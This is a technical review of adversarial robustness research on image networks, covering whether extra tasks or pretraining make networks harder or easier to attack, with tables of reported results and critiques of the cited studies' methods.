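The main theoretical reason to expect extra tasks to make a shared network harder to attack is that the tasks' gradients partly cancel. Mao and colleagues developed this argument and tested it by training the same kind of network with and without additional tasks. They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable partly because they learn too few tasks. In later experiments with more networks and stronger attacks, the benefit was much less reliable.

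### How gradients cancel

Near a given input, the loss is almost a linear function of the pixel values, so a small perturbation $\delta$ changes it by about $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$. An attacker with an L2 budget of $\epsilon$ does best by moving along the gradient, which raises the loss by

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2.$$

To first order, a network's vulnerability is therefore proportional to the length of its input gradient. When the perturbation is limited in L-infinity norm, this length is the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

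Suppose a network performs $M$ tasks and the attacker tries to raise the average of their losses. The gradient of the average loss is the average of the task gradients $g_1, \dots, g_M$. If these have mean zero and the same typical length $\sigma$, and every pair has correlation $r$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i\right\|_2^2 = \frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\,r\sigma^2}{M^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(M-1)r}{M}.$$

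Relative to a single task, vulnerability is multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)r}{M}}.$$

| Number of tasks | Factor if $r = 0$ | Factor if $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.71 |

Training on four tasks with uncorrelated gradients halves the vulnerability relative to training on one, but if the gradients have a correlation of 0.5, the vulnerability falls only to 0.79 of its single-task value. As the number of tasks grows, this ratio approaches $\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the correlation between gradients. The first few correlated tasks therefore give most of the benefit, and adding more cannot bring the vulnerability to zero.

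### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns an attacker trying to raise the average loss across all tasks. With four uncorrelated tasks, a perturbation along the averaged gradient raises each task's loss half as much as a perturbation aimed at that task alone, because the attacker splits one perturbation budget across four tasks. An attacker targeting only one task follows that task's gradient, which still has length $\sigma$. Training on other tasks might also shorten that gradient, but the theorem doesn't imply that it would.

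In one test, Mao and colleagues used an already trained network for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. They did no further training and treated each output pixel as a separate task. As they attacked larger random sets of pixels at once, the joint gradient became smaller and accuracy under attack rose. The network did not change, so accuracy rose only because the attack had become harder.

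The assumptions are also demanding. Mao and colleagues justify the assumption of zero mean by saying the model has converged, but convergence concerns the gradient with respect to the network's weights, not its input. The assumption of equal lengths failed in their measurements. The joint gradient mostly became shorter as they added tasks, but not when they added depth estimation. They attribute this exception to the wide range of values that depth can take.

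### Results on street scenes and rooms

Mao and colleagues used two datasets. Cityscapes contains photographs of urban driving, and they used it to train networks on segmentation, depth estimation and reconstruction of the input image. Taskonomy contains indoor photographs with labels for many tasks, and they used 11 of those tasks. All their attacks limited the L-infinity norm of the perturbation.

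Under a joint attack on all of a network's tasks on Cityscapes, the depth error was 5.81 for a network trained on all three tasks and 6.81 for one trained on depth alone. The segmentation score was 16.36 for the three-task network and 15.75 for one trained on segmentation alone. This score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes, with a maximum of 100. The comparison favours the three-task network because only its attacker had to divide the budget between tasks.

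Attacking only the main task is a fairer comparison. The table gives Cityscapes results for an L-infinity budget of 4 levels out of 255. The Houdini attack targets the overlap score directly.

| Test | Segmentation alone | Segmentation with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.58 | 49.61 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 13.04 | 14.76 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.15 | 11.22 |
| Houdini, 100 steps | 5.04 | 6.24 |

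The extra task helped, but 100 steps of PGD lowered both networks' scores by about 38 points and left them only about one point apart. The same attack raised the depth error from 1.80 to 10.80 in a network trained only on depth, and from 1.79 to 9.69 in one also trained on segmentation. Adding both segmentation and reconstruction, with a smaller weight, gave an error of 10.41 under attack, which is worse than adding either one alone.

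On Taskonomy, Mao and colleagues paired each of the 11 main tasks with each of the other ten and attacked the main task. Under attack, 90 of the 110 pairs did better than the main task's single-task network, and the average relative improvement over all pairs was 10.23%. The two depth tasks improved by about 23% on average and the other nine by about 7%, though one of the nine, image reconstruction, became slightly worse. The segmentation score under attack rose from 13.36 to between 13.78 and 19.32, depending on the extra task. The single-task segmentation network scored 43.19 on clean images. Without an attack, 70 of the 110 pairs did better than the single-task network.

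The 90 improvements out of 110 pairs are much weaker evidence than they appear, because Mao and colleagues tried two weights for the extra task in each pair and kept the one with the higher robust accuracy. The single-task baseline was not selected this way. If the extra task had no effect and results varied only by luck, the better of two networks would still beat a third in two cases out of three, or about 73 of 110. The pairs also share baselines, so one baseline that scored low by chance can produce ten apparent improvements. The 17 improvements beyond the 73 expected from selection alone are still some evidence of a real effect.

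### A replication with 935 networks

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the study on Taskonomy with 935 multi-task models and varied the conditions. They confirmed that adding tasks reduced vulnerability to L2 attacks, but it did not reliably reduce vulnerability to L-infinity attacks, whether those targeted one task or all of them. The benefit was also unreliable for perturbation budgets above 4/255. Larger networks did worse still. When the attack targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task models built on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts.

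The contrast between norms may be partly due to the size of the perturbations. Ghamizi and colleagues report the same budget, 8/255, for both norms. On a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 13.9, over 400 times an L2 budget of 8/255. The L2 attacks therefore stayed much closer to the original image, where the theorem's linear approximation is most accurate.

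The choice of norm can also matter in itself. Suppose two tasks depend on entirely different pixels. An L2 attacker has to divide the budget between the two sets of pixels, so attacking both tasks is harder than attacking one. An L-infinity attacker can change every pixel by the full amount, so a single perturbation can attack both tasks at full strength. The tasks' gradients are uncorrelated, which is the favorable case in the theorem, but they don't cancel in the L1 norm because they involve different pixels.

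Ghamizi and colleagues measured relative vulnerability, which is the increase in error under attack divided by the error on clean images. A value of 1 means the attack doubles the error. The table shows their results for five main tasks when the task weights were equal and the attack targeted only the main task. Each range covers four networks, each trained with a different extra task.

| Main task | PGD: alone | PGD: one extra task | Auto-PGD: alone | Auto-PGD: one extra task |
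|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88–0.92 |
| Depth (z-buffer) | 5.61 | 5.28–6.88 | 23.88 | 13.50–24.98 |
| Depth (Euclidean) | 6.40 | 5.93–8.31 | 20.15 | 15.08–26.00 |
| Surface normals | 10.82 | 7.43–9.48 | 19.02 | 12.99–17.76 |
| Occlusion edges | 22.57 | 12.93–19.29 | 81.77 | 135.4–171.8 |

Of the 20 pairs, 11 were less vulnerable than the single-task network under PGD, and 9 were under Auto-PGD. These counts are close to chance, but the effect was consistent for some tasks. Every extra task helped with surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, under both attacks. For occlusion edges, the outlines where one object hides another, every extra task seemed to help under PGD but hurt under Auto-PGD. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the edge networks. Mao and colleagues relied on PGD for their Taskonomy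 pairs, with more steps but a fixed step size.

The paper's text describes single-task networks as no more vulnerable than multi-task ones on any task, but these figures show that they are more vulnerable on surface normals and on edges under PGD.

### Marginal vulnerability

To explain why some tasks help and others harm, Ghamizi and colleagues defined marginal vulnerability, which is the change in a model's vulnerability when one more task joins those under attack. With equal weights, they proved that this change is at most about

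$$\epsilon\left(\mathbb{E}\|g_{N+1}\| + \max_{i \le N}\mathbb{E}\|g_i\|\right),$$

where $g_{N+1}$ is the gradient of the new task and $g_1, \dots, g_N$ are those of the existing ones. The number of tasks doesn't appear in the bound. What appears is the gradient of the new task and that of the most vulnerable existing task.

Dropping the assumption of equal gradient lengths from the cancellation argument shows the effect directly. Three uncorrelated tasks with gradients of length 1 have an average gradient of length $\sqrt{3}/3$, or 0.58. The length of a fourth task's gradient decides what happens next:

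| Length of the fourth gradient | Length of the average of all four |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.53 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.87 |

A fourth task reduces vulnerability only if its gradient is less than about one and a half times as long as the others. A longer gradient adds more vulnerability than the cancellation removes. The theorem's bound is much looser. In the last row it allows an increase of $4\epsilon$, while the actual increase is about $0.29\epsilon$. The bound allows for a vulnerable task to do harm, but it doesn't prove that one will.

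Ghamizi and colleagues therefore also trained a network on five tasks and then attacked a growing set of them. Vulnerability often rose as the set grew, and most of the increase came when segmentation joined. But this result depends on the measure. Segmentation used a cross-entropy loss and the other tasks used absolute error, so their losses are on different scales. By the relative measure in the earlier table, segmentation was the least vulnerable of the five tasks, partly because its error, which is 1 minus the overlap, can't exceed 1. A developer who wants to add only "robust" tasks has to choose between these measures.

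Training every combination of tasks to find a robust one takes a lot of compute, so Ghamizi and colleagues looked for predictors that need less. Vulnerability with ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.94 with vulnerability with ResNet-50, and performance on clean images had a correlation of 0.98 with robustness. The second correlation doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that clean performance is a poor guide to robustness. The reported significance levels fit a sample of about 25 combinations, the number in the five-by-five table. Vulnerability in that table ranges from below 1 for segmentation to above 20 for edges, so a correlation over the whole table could be high merely because the tasks differ, and it may not help anyone choose the best extra task for a given main task.

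### Reweighting and stronger attacks

If a vulnerable task dominates the joint loss, giving it less weight in training might help. Ghamizi and colleagues tried this with weights that the creators of Taskonomy had published. Under PGD, all 20 pairs became less vulnerable than with equal weights. The improvement disappeared when they changed the attack, as the results for depth (z-buffer) with segmentation as the extra task show:

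| Attack on depth | Equal weights | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.74 | 1.25 |
| Auto-PGD | 17.17 | 18.27 |
| Weighted Gradient Descent | 12.86 | 12.66 |

Ghamizi and colleagues designed Weighted Gradient Descent, an adaptive attack on multi-task models. At each step, it adjusts the weight of each task's gradient based on how that task's current loss compares with its starting value. Auto-PGD does not use the task weights, but it was enough to remove the robustness benefit of adding tasks. They attributed the earlier success to gradient masking.

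### Attacks balanced across tasks

Adding up the task losses is a poor way to attack several tasks at once. If the segmentation gradient has length 5 and the depth gradient has length 0.1, their sum points almost entirely along the segmentation gradient, and depth escapes. Some of the apparent difficulty of joint attacks could come from this imbalance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, corrected it by maximising the average relative increase in loss,

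$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{L_i(x+\delta) - L_i(x)}{L_i(x)}.$$

To first order, this means dividing each task's gradient by that task's loss before adding them up. Each step of the attack moves every pixel value in the direction

$$\text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\nabla_x L_i}{L_i}\right).$$

The correction adds almost no overhead and fits into FGSM, PGD or Auto-PGD. Zhang and colleagues also found it stronger than Weighted Gradient Descent, which they say worsens the imbalance by giving more weight to the tasks the attack has already damaged most. *Robust Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks Using Min-Max Optimization* instead adjusts the weights during the attack to increase the damage to the least damaged task.

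Zhang and colleagues tested networks with different amounts of sharing on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes labeled for segmentation, depth and surface normals. The designs ranged from three separate networks, one per task, to a single network in which the tasks shared all five blocks of layers in the backbone. The balanced version of Auto-PGD caused an average relative drop in performance across tasks of 87.58% for the separate networks and 108.57% for the fully shared one. An attack on the summed losses caused drops of 58.30% and 67.42%, respectively.

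They then attacked one task at a time and measured the damage to every task. The carry-over ratio is the average damage to the other tasks divided by the damage to the attacked task.

| Shared blocks | Attack on segmentation | Attack on surface normals | Attack on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate networks) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
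| 4 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 5 (fully shared) | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

For attacks on segmentation, full sharing made the ratio 23 times as high, a large multiple because the starting value was close to zero. The ratio roughly tripled for surface normals and rose by half for depth. Mao and colleagues suggested that in a self-driving car, one task could still prevent an accident after an attack on another. These results make that less likely when the tasks share most of their layers.

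Shared layers seem to remove much of the cancellation that was supposed to make multi-task learning robust. For tiny L2 perturbations and gradients of equal length, moving along one task's gradient raises another task's loss $r$ times as much as the first task's, where $r$ is the correlation between the gradients, so the carry-over ratio equals $r$. The attacks here were neither tiny nor L2, but as a rough guide, treating the ratios 0.02 and 0.46 as correlations gives vulnerability factors of 0.59 and 0.80 for three tasks.

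Zhang and colleagues go further and describe a fundamental trade-off between the accuracy gained from sharing and robustness. Their evidence on overall damage is mixed. On NYUv2, the balanced Auto-PGD attack did the most damage (122.50%) to a network that shared very little (61 million parameters, compared with 64 million for the separate networks and 21 million for the fully shared one). On five Taskonomy tasks, damage instead fell from 270.25% for separate networks to 192.85% with full sharing. The evidence that sharing spreads an attack from one task to others is stronger than the evidence that it increases overall damage.

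An attacker can also exploit shared layers without damaging every task. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) studies attacks that reach a task through the layers it shares with others. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) develops a method to degrade one chosen task while preserving the rest, so an operator could not detect the attack from results on the other tasks.

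### Extra tasks during adversarial training

All the networks so far had ordinary training and did badly under strong attacks. Adversarial training changes the results much more than an extra task does. On Cityscapes, Mao and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the segmentation score under the Houdini attack from 5.04 to 17.05. Adding depth estimation to adversarial training raised that score to 19.45 and the clean score from 41.95 to 43.27, although both clean scores were below the 48.58 of ordinary training. In their multi-task procedure, they also attacked every batch of images twice, once on segmentation alone and once on both tasks, so some of the extra robustness may come from training on more varied attacks.

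Zhang and colleagues trained fully shared networks on NYUv2 against several kinds of attack. The table shows the damage that two PGD attacks then caused.

| Attack used in training | Damage from attack on depth | Damage from balanced attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105.74% | 88.51% |
| Segmentation only | 16.70% | 19.92% |
| Surface normals only | 25.52% | 29.26% |
| Depth only | 14.12% | 20.31% |
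| Sum of all losses | 13.16% | 16.62% |
| Balanced | 12.76% | 16.64% |

Training against attacks on segmentation protected depth almost as well as training against attacks on depth itself, so shared layers can transfer robustness between tasks as well as damage. Balancing the attacks made them stronger but brought no clear benefit in training. Training against attacks lowered average performance on clean images by 13.75% to 16.53%. The table measures damage relative to each network's own clean performance, so its figures don't include this drop.

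The most systematic attempt to use extra tasks as a defence is guided adversarial training (*GAT*; Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which attaches an extra task to a classifier during adversarial training and removes it afterwards. The method attacks only the main task. At each step it automatically weights the clean and adversarial losses, seeking an update that reduces them all, and it penalises sharp disagreement between the task gradients. The extra task can be one that needs no human labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated or how its pieces have been shuffled. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

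| Extra task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.49% | 39.09% | 27.01% |
| Vehicle or animal | 73.70% | 48.38% | 32.54% |
| Rotation | 56.51% | 36.13% | 13.82% |
| Shuffled pieces | 43.99% | 32.95% | 29.63% |

The gain from the vehicle-or-animal task shrinks from 9.3 points under PGD to 5.5 under AutoAttack, the stronger test. The AutoAttack figure for shuffled pieces is harder to accept because it is higher than the 23.00% robust accuracy that network had under Auto-PGD alone. AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD, so robust accuracy on the same images can't be higher under AutoAttack.

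Robustness depended far more on which task was added than on whether one was added. Robust accuracy was 0.5% with depth estimation as the extra task and 42.23% with image reconstruction. On chest X-rays, adding the task of predicting the patient's gender raised the robust AUC for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from 58.75% to 83.34%, while adding age prediction lowered it. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a patient with the disease above one without it, so guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, robustness peaked with three tasks in total.

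The successful CIFAR-10 task, labeling each image as a vehicle or an animal, is an odd way to add breadth because the image's ten-class label already determines the answer. With equal weights on all the losses, the same task gave 83.00% clean accuracy and 32.16% robust accuracy, and that robust accuracy is lower than adversarial training achieved without any extra task. Much of the gain therefore depends on how the method weights clean and adversarial losses.

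Ghamizi and colleagues also tested the cancellation argument more directly. Consistent with the argument, adversarially trained networks had lower robust accuracy when the gradients of two tasks pointed in similar directions (correlation −0.87). They found no such relationship among networks with ordinary training, which the original claim was about.

Protection transferred better between related tasks. When the researchers trained only against attacks on the extra task and then attacked the main one, robust accuracy was 41.98% with the vehicle-or-animal task, 12.22% with rotation and 1.64% with shuffled pieces. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because cancellation favours tasks with unrelated gradients, but training against attacks on one task protects another only if the two are closely related.

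### From small networks to foundation models

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of an added task because the architecture and images stay the same, whereas released models also differ in size, data and training method. A few controlled experiments are enough to refute the general claim that learning more tasks makes a network robust. They are weaker evidence of how much robustness a large model gains or loses from broad training.

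The networks in these studies were mostly small and handled at most 11 tasks. The added tasks were new labels for the same images, so the experiments tested breadth of tasks, not domains. Each task also had its own decoder, whereas a large image-text or language model often produces every answer through the same layers. If attacks continue to carry over more between tasks as the tasks share more of the network, as they did on NYUv2, such a model should be easier to attack on many tasks at once.

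Attacks on large pretrained vision models fit that expectation. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) perturb an image to disrupt the shared backbone's features, without choosing a task in advance. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that one such method harmed zero-shot classification, retrieval, captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. Adversarial texts also tend to carry over between tasks, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues use this in *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* to attack models whose internals they can't see.

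Models that handle several image-text tasks in one system allow a more precise test. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) introduced a 3,000-image benchmark in which a single perturbation must change an object's apparent identity in captioning, object detection, object localisation and region labelling. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) shows examples in which the caption and region label for one perturbed image name the same wrong object.

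That consistency is a problem for a defence that relies on tasks disagreeing. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of an object detector and a segmentation model and treats a mismatch as a sign of attack. The NYUv2 results suggest that this check works better with separate models than with one shared model, because an attack on segmentation barely affected the other tasks when they had their own networks. The paper proposes comparing more than two tasks but warns, citing Ghamizi and colleagues' replication, that adding a vulnerable task may make the whole system less robust. How the detection rate depends on the number of tasks is an open question.

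## Comparisons of fine-tuned networks with networks trained from scratch

Developers often fine-tune a network that has already been trained on a large general dataset, and seldom train one on all its tasks at once. This earlier training, called pretraining, gives the network features that transfer. For image networks, the usual dataset is ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. To find out what else carries over from pretraining, researchers compare the fine-tuned network with one of the same design trained from scratch, starting from random weights.

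Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, compared ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with ones fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. Full fine-tuning updated all the weights, and partial fine-tuning updated only the last layer. They used seven datasets: five photograph collections, CIFAR-10, and Alphabet, their own set of noisy pictures of the 26 letters. They attacked the networks with ten-step PGD.

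| Dataset | Clean: scratch | Clean: full | Clean: partial | Attacked: scratch | Attacked: full | Attacked: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62% | 89.78% | 86.45% | 40.23% | 15.70% | 3.38% |
| NICO | 81.29% | 94.27% | 91.03% | 53.45% | 28.33% | 10.34% |
| Flowers | 61.29% | 91.98% | 87.98% | 55.96% | 27.86% | 8.23% |
| Cars | 74.54% | 81.25% | 41.90% | 53.61% | 18.57% | 0.12% |
| Food | 74.52% | 78.93% | 58.59% | 28.24% | 22.30% | 0.74% |
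| CIFAR-10 | 95.44% | 95.54% | 78.48% | 57.33% | 1.34% | 0.00% |
| Alphabet | 100.00% | 99.94% | 59.60% | 99.92% | 2.90% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was about 95.5% with or without pretraining, but robust accuracy was 1.34% with pretraining and 57.33% without. On Pets, pretraining with full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 29 points and lowered robust accuracy by 25 points.

### Budget and attack strength

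The paper gives the L-infinity budget as 0.5, without a unit. This makes sense only if colour values run from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 could turn any picture uniform grey, and the budget of 2.0 that the researchers also tested would exceed the whole range. The budget is therefore half a level, a quarter of the one that reduced CLIP's average accuracy to 0.35%. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so rounding would remove or alter most perturbations this small. The experiment therefore compares how soon the networks start to fail. Both kinds fail at larger budgets, and at 2 levels PGD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.14% for the network trained from scratch and 0.00% for the fine-tuned one.

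Most of the gaps also shrank when Zhang and colleagues ran a stronger attack, AutoAttack, on the networks trained from scratch and the fully fine-tuned ones, again with a budget of half a level.

| Dataset | AutoAttack: scratch | AutoAttack: full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 5.61% | 1.04% |
| NICO | 13.06% | 5.57% |
| Flowers | 3.48% | 11.35% |
| Cars | 3.46% | 2.46% |
| Food | 2.45% | 0.20% |
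| CIFAR-10 | 18.61% | 0.41% |
| Alphabet | 99.69% | 0.00% |

The Flowers network trained from scratch had 55.96% robust accuracy under PGD but only 3.48% under AutoAttack. PGD with four times the budget still left it at 39.31%. Gradient masking is the likely reason that the weaker attack reduced accuracy so much less than the stronger one, even with a larger budget, and it probably explains much of the apparent robustness of the networks trained from scratch.

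Zhang and colleagues write that the fine-tuned networks were less robust by every criterion, but two of their own results contradict this. The fine-tuned network did better on Flowers under AutoAttack, and on Food under a one-step FGSM attack with a budget of 2 levels, where it scored 4.97% and the network trained from scratch scored 4.29%. On Pets, NICO, Cars and Food, the network trained from scratch scored between 1 and 7.5 points higher under AutoAttack. The gaps were large only on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, the two datasets on which pretraining didn't improve clean accuracy, and there it made the network fail under much smaller changes to the input.

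### Tracing the fragility to the pretrained network

Fine-tuned networks could be fragile because they inherited fragile features or because fine-tuning created new ones. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang and colleagues used targeted universal perturbations, patterns that each make a network assign most images to one chosen class. A pattern shows what the network responds to, because the network assigns it to that class even with no image underneath. The fine-tuned Alphabet network classified one pattern as the letter A with 100% confidence, although it looked like noise to a person. The corresponding pattern for the network trained from scratch contained visible parts of the letter.

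The researchers then applied each finished pattern to its Alphabet network at successive points in training. The fine-tuned network's pattern already worked in the first batches, before the network had learned much from the letters. They also computed patterns using only the ImageNet network and tested them on networks trained on the other datasets. These patterns greatly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but hardly affected those trained from scratch.

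This is good evidence that fragile features survived fine-tuning. It doesn't show that they account for the whole difference in robustness, because a pattern computed on one network usually works better on a network that began as its copy than on an unrelated one.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this inheritance to the difficulty of ImageNet. They argue that a network of limited capacity can't separate 1,000 classes with robust features alone, so it also learns non-robust ones, which fine-tuning then reuses on an easier task that doesn't need them. Consistent with this, they found that smaller pretrained networks and harder source tasks generally led to less robust fine-tuned networks. Robustness also fell more when the new dataset was further from ImageNet, measured by comparing the pretrained network's features for the two datasets. That correlation is based on seven datasets, and the two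 where almost all robustness was lost, CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, strongly influence it.

### Pretraining can pass on robustness too

If fragile features survive fine-tuning, robust ones might too. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, then fine-tuned it for five epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, again with adversarial training. The attack used 20 steps of PGD and could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, 16 times the limit in the main tests by Zhang and colleagues.

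| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Pretraining again left clean accuracy unchanged, but this time it raised robust accuracy by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100. Under a stronger attack with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts, the pretrained network's robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images was 52.9%, still 7.1 points above the score of the network trained from scratch under the weaker attack.

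The sample-size theorem of Schmidt and colleagues left open whether images from other datasets could help. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues they did, even when they showed different things. Removing 153 ImageNet classes related to those in CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by only 1.04 points in a smaller network. The benefit depended on the attack used during pretraining. Pretraining without an adversary, or with one that aimed at chosen wrong classes, gave no substantial robustness.

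They also froze the robust ImageNet layers and adversarially trained only the last layer on the new dataset. Robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than that of a network adversarially trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues had found that freezing layers during fine-tuning made networks more fragile, but their frozen layers came from ordinary pretraining.

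### Frozen and fully fine-tuned layers

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019) trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, with or without PGD examples. They then retrained its last layer, its last 18 layers or all 56 on CIFAR-10, keeping any other layers frozen. The table shows robust accuracy against PGD with a budget of 8 levels, with clean accuracy in brackets.

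| CIFAR-100 training | CIFAR-10 training | Last layer retrained | Last 18 retrained | All retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.0% (73.1%) | 0.0% (91.2%) | 0.0% (92.6%) |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 12.0% (64.9%) | 12.5% (84.6%) | 0.0% (91.4%) |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 0.0% (52.2%) | 1.0% (60.8%) | 39.2% (81.5%) |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 20.3% (61.3%) | 39.1% (81.3%) | 41.3% (82.6%) |

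A robust source network kept some robustness through ordinary retraining if most of its layers stayed frozen, but lost all of it if every layer was retrained. Adversarially training the last layer did not make a network robust when the frozen layers came from ordinary training.

Some algebra explains both results. Let $f(x)$ be the features that the frozen layers compute, and let the last layer score class $j$ as $w_j \cdot f(x)$. For an image of class $y$, the margin over class $j$ is $(w_y - w_j)\cdot f(x)$. Suppose no perturbation within the budget moves the features by more than $B$, so that

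$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le B.$$

The margin then falls by at most

$$\|w_y - w_j\|_2\, B,$$

and the answer stays correct if every margin is larger than that. The value of $B$ depends on the image and the frozen layers but not on the last layer. A robust source network has a small $B$, so a new last layer can be robust without ever training on an attack, provided that the features separate the new classes by wide margins and that $B$ stays small on the new images. Full fine-tuning changes $f$ itself. The ordinary loss contains nothing that keeps $B$ small, so $B$ can grow whenever a fragile feature improves clean accuracy.

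When the frozen layers are fragile, an attacker can often alter a cat picture slightly so that its features fall among those of dog pictures. The last layer receives only the features, so it cannot distinguish the altered picture from a dog picture, whatever its weights are.

Davchev and colleagues report that a robust source network raised robustness to 41.3%, from 36.1% for adversarial training from scratch. An ordinary CIFAR-100 network reached 39.2% after full adversarial retraining, so most of the 5.2-point gain didn't require a robust source. The gain from ImageNet may be larger because CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images.

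The difference between frozen and retrained layers also helps to reconcile findings that seem to disagree. *Evaluating the transferability of adversarial robustness to target domains* compares 11 ways of training on a source domain with three ways of retraining on the target and finds that retraining has only a minor effect on robustness. In that study the networks learned their internal features on the source domain alone, so retraining could not erase them. Robustness carried over best with methods that don't depend on the training data. One such method limits how fast a network's output can change. This limit can hold for any input, whereas adversarial training makes a network stable only around its training images and similar ones.

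Other experiments confirm that robustness can partly survive ordinary retraining. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) trained target networks only on unmodified examples, so any robustness had to come from the source network, and used methods that limit forgetting to preserve it. Wünsch's bachelor's thesis, *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2026), retained about 66% of the robustness when moving from digits to letters and from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, in between a tenth and a 250th of the time needed for adversarial training from scratch. Robustness can also transfer to a domain without retraining on it. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, networks adversarially trained on several domains remained robust on an unseen one, and how much robustness they retained had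 little relation to how similar the domains looked.

### Robustness to noise and blur

Full fine-tuning also reduces robustness to random corruptions. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to networks for object detection, segmentation and CIFAR-10 classification. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on heavily altered images and with a Swin Transformer, a newer architecture, without such training. The table shows the relative drop in performance under corruption after full fine-tuning.

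| Network | ImageNet, before fine-tuning | Object detection | Segmentation | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 17.3% | 26.5% | 24.4% | 5.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained on altered images | 9.1% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Swin Transformer | 15.1% | 18.1% | 15.3% | 7.3% |

Training on altered images nearly halved the performance drop from image corruption on ImageNet but reduced it by less than a fifth in detection. With frozen layers, the network trained on altered images kept more of this benefit. Its detection performance dropped by an average of 18.1% across the four groups of corruption, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary network.

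Yamada and Otani argue that robustness from the architecture survives fine-tuning better because it isn't stored in the weights, where fine-tuning could erase it. The detection and segmentation results fit this explanation, but the CIFAR-10 results don't, because the Swin Transformer had the largest drop there and the ordinary ResNet-50 had the smallest.

They also fine-tuned adversarially trained ImageNet networks and concluded that adversarial training doesn't help transfer robustness to corruptions. The network that withstood corruption best on ImageNet did worst after fine-tuning. Yet all four networks lost less in detection (20.8% to 24.4%) than the ordinary ResNet-50, although the more strongly trained ones started from lower clean scores.

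### One attack for many domains

If networks inherit or independently learn the same fragile features, an attack on one should work on others. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained a generator, a network that perturbs any image in a single pass. They trained it on paintings to attack VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. The generator changed 99.58% of VGG-16's predictions on ImageNet photographs while altering each pixel value by at most 10 levels. It also changed 98.97% of predictions by the closely related VGG-19, but only 47.90% of those by ResNet-152.

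The generator reached success rates near 99% without training on ImageNet photographs, but it was trained against an ImageNet network. Using paintings instead of ImageNet images barely affected the result, so the useful information came from the network.

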